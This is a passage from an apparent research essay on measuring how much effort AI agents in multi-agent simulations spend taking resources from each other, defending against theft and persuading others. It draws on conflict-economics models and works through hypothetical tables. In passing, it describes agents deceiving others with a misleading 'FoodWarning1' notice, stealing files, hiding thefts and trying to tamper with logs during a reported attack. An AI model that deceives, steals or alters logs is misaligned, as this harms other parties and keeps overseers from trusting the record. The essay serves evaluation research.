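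The next step is to measure the resources used by each sorted action. Tokens are the simplest unit, but their price differs between models, and counting them leaves out tools and fees. Computing time works well if all the agents run on the same machines. Money is the best unit for comparing agents that use different models.

Whatever unit researchers use, they need a rule for counting the earlier material an agent rereads at each step. Suppose an agent has built up 50,000 tokens of earlier material and then writes a 500-token command that takes another agent's file. If every token processed in that step counts as appropriation, the theft used 50,500 tokens, but if only new text counts, it used 500. One reasonable rule is to assign rereading to the activity for which the agent first collected the material. Publishing the results under different rules would show how much the choice matters.

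The appropriation share is then a simple division, but it depends on which categories count. If the things the agents were competing for were worth 400 in total, the same log also gives D:

| What counts as appropriation | Cost | Appropriation share | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking | 80 | 8% | 20% |
| Taking and defence | 200 | 20% | 50% |
| Taking and persuasion | 260 | 26% | 65% |
| Taking, persuasion and defence | 380 | 38% | 95% |

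Appropriation by definition includes defence, as well as persuasion meant to win something a rival would otherwise get. The widest count, which gives a share of 38 percent, therefore fits best here. But if half of the persuasion was answering clients' questions about the work, that half would be production, and the share would fall to 29 percent. Researchers should publish the four categories separately so that others can recalculate the share.

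The waste is what remains after subtracting transfers and benefits to third parties. If 30 of the persuasion units were fees paid to a platform, and clients got information worth 90 from the agents' pitches, the waste would be 380 − 30 − 90 = 260.

Small sorting mistakes can greatly increase the measured cost of taking because production is so much larger than taking. If the person or program sorting the actions wrongly counts 5 percent of production as taking, the measured cost rises from 80 to 111, an increase of almost 40 percent. Two people could sort a random sample by hand to estimate how often such mistakes occur.

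A single run would not be enough either. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's token use on the same task could differ by a factor of up to 30 between runs. Runs that used more tokens often involved repeatedly opening and editing the same files, and they were not reliably more successful. If the agents in the example got stuck and spent twice as much on production, the appropriation share would fall from 38 to 23 percent, even though they fought just as much.

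### Separating an agent's disposition from its incentives

Whether a share of 38 percent shows that the agents are aggressive depends on how decisive conflict is, which Hirshleifer's model represents as m. In that model, the equilibrium share for two equal agents is 33 percent at m = 0.5 and 50 percent at m = 1. Agents at 38 percent would be fighting more than self-interest requires if m were 0.5, and less if m were 1.

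D has the same problem. With m = 1, a D of 95 percent is almost twice the equilibrium value for two contestants but exactly the equilibrium value for twenty. In Dickson and colleagues' general formula, D depends on decisiveness, the number of contestants, the size of the prize and the contestants' preferences, so one measurement of D cannot isolate any of them.

Researchers could separate them by changing one incentive at a time while keeping the AI model and the rest of the prompt the same. They could, for example, change how secure the agents' holdings are. In a model by Skaperdas and Vaidya, two groups fight over land, but part of it is secure, so neither can take it. With m = 1, each group spends a quarter of the value of the insecure land on arms. If half of the insecure land becomes secure, spending on arms halves, and if all of it does, the groups stop arming.

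The table applies this to three imaginary agents. Each plays against a program that always spends the equilibrium amount.

| Value that agents can take from each other | Equilibrium spending | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 120 |
| 200 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 120 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Agent A follows its incentives, so better security would be enough to stop it from fighting. Agent B overspends by half, but only when there is something to win. Agent C spends the same amount even when it can gain nothing, so it either wants to fight for the sake of fighting or doesn't understand the rules. A test with only the first row would have ranked B as the most aggressive, although better security would not stop C. Asking the agents to calculate a few payoffs before the game would help rule out misunderstanding.

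The tests could also vary the contest's decisiveness, m. Lowering m from 1 to 0.5 halves equilibrium spending in a Tullock contest between two equal rivals, so an agent that spends the same at both values isn't responding to its chances of winning. People would be a useful comparison in all these tests, since many of them spend money even when the prize is zero.

### What could go wrong

Many actions can serve either production or appropriation. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, understanding code and reasoning about its weaknesses together used 60.4 percent of the tokens. An agent meant to repair a flaw and one meant to break in through it could do exactly the same work until the last step, which may use very few tokens. Researchers could put this ambiguous work in a separate category and report a range. If 100 of the 620 production units in the example were ambiguous, the appropriation share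 would be between 38 and 48 percent.

Deterrence may not appear in a log. Suppose an agent used 500 units to build strong defences before the recording began, and nobody has attacked it since. If the defences last for ten periods as long as the log, it would be fair to count 50 units towards each period, which would raise the share in the example from 38 to 41 percent. An agent may also hand over resources because it fears an attack, and in the log this could look like a gift or an ordinary trade.

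In a simulation, researchers can test for deterrence in a way they cannot in a human economy. They can save the state of the simulated world, remove an agent's defences and run it again. If other agents then attack more often over many runs, the defences were deterring them.

Thefts that take little effort barely affect the appropriation share, as with the thief whose victim didn't resist. In *Human Values Matter*, a successful attacker gets everything its victim has and the victim leaves the simulation, but the attack takes no effort beyond the computing needed to choose it. Any report of the share therefore also has to state how much value was taken without the holder's consent.

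Agents may also describe taking from others as productive work. One agent in *TerraLingua* posted a notice called "FoodWarning1", which cautioned others that food was sparse in the south. The researchers classified it as strategic deception, but someone judging by the name alone would have counted it as a public service. Classification should therefore depend on how an action changes what others have or can get, not on how the agent describes it.

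The log of agents' actions may be unreliable. Agents tried to tamper with logs in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Researchers would need to keep the log where the agents can't change it and compare it with a separate record of everyone's holdings. If an agent's holdings fall and no logged action explains the loss, the log is incomplete.

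To estimate how much taking they overlook, researchers could add some made-up thefts to the log before sorting it. If they catch only 60 percent of these, they could estimate the true amount of taking at about 133 units instead of the 80 they detected, which would raise the narrowest share from 8 to 13 percent. Even that estimate would be too low if the agents hide their thefts better than the researchers do.
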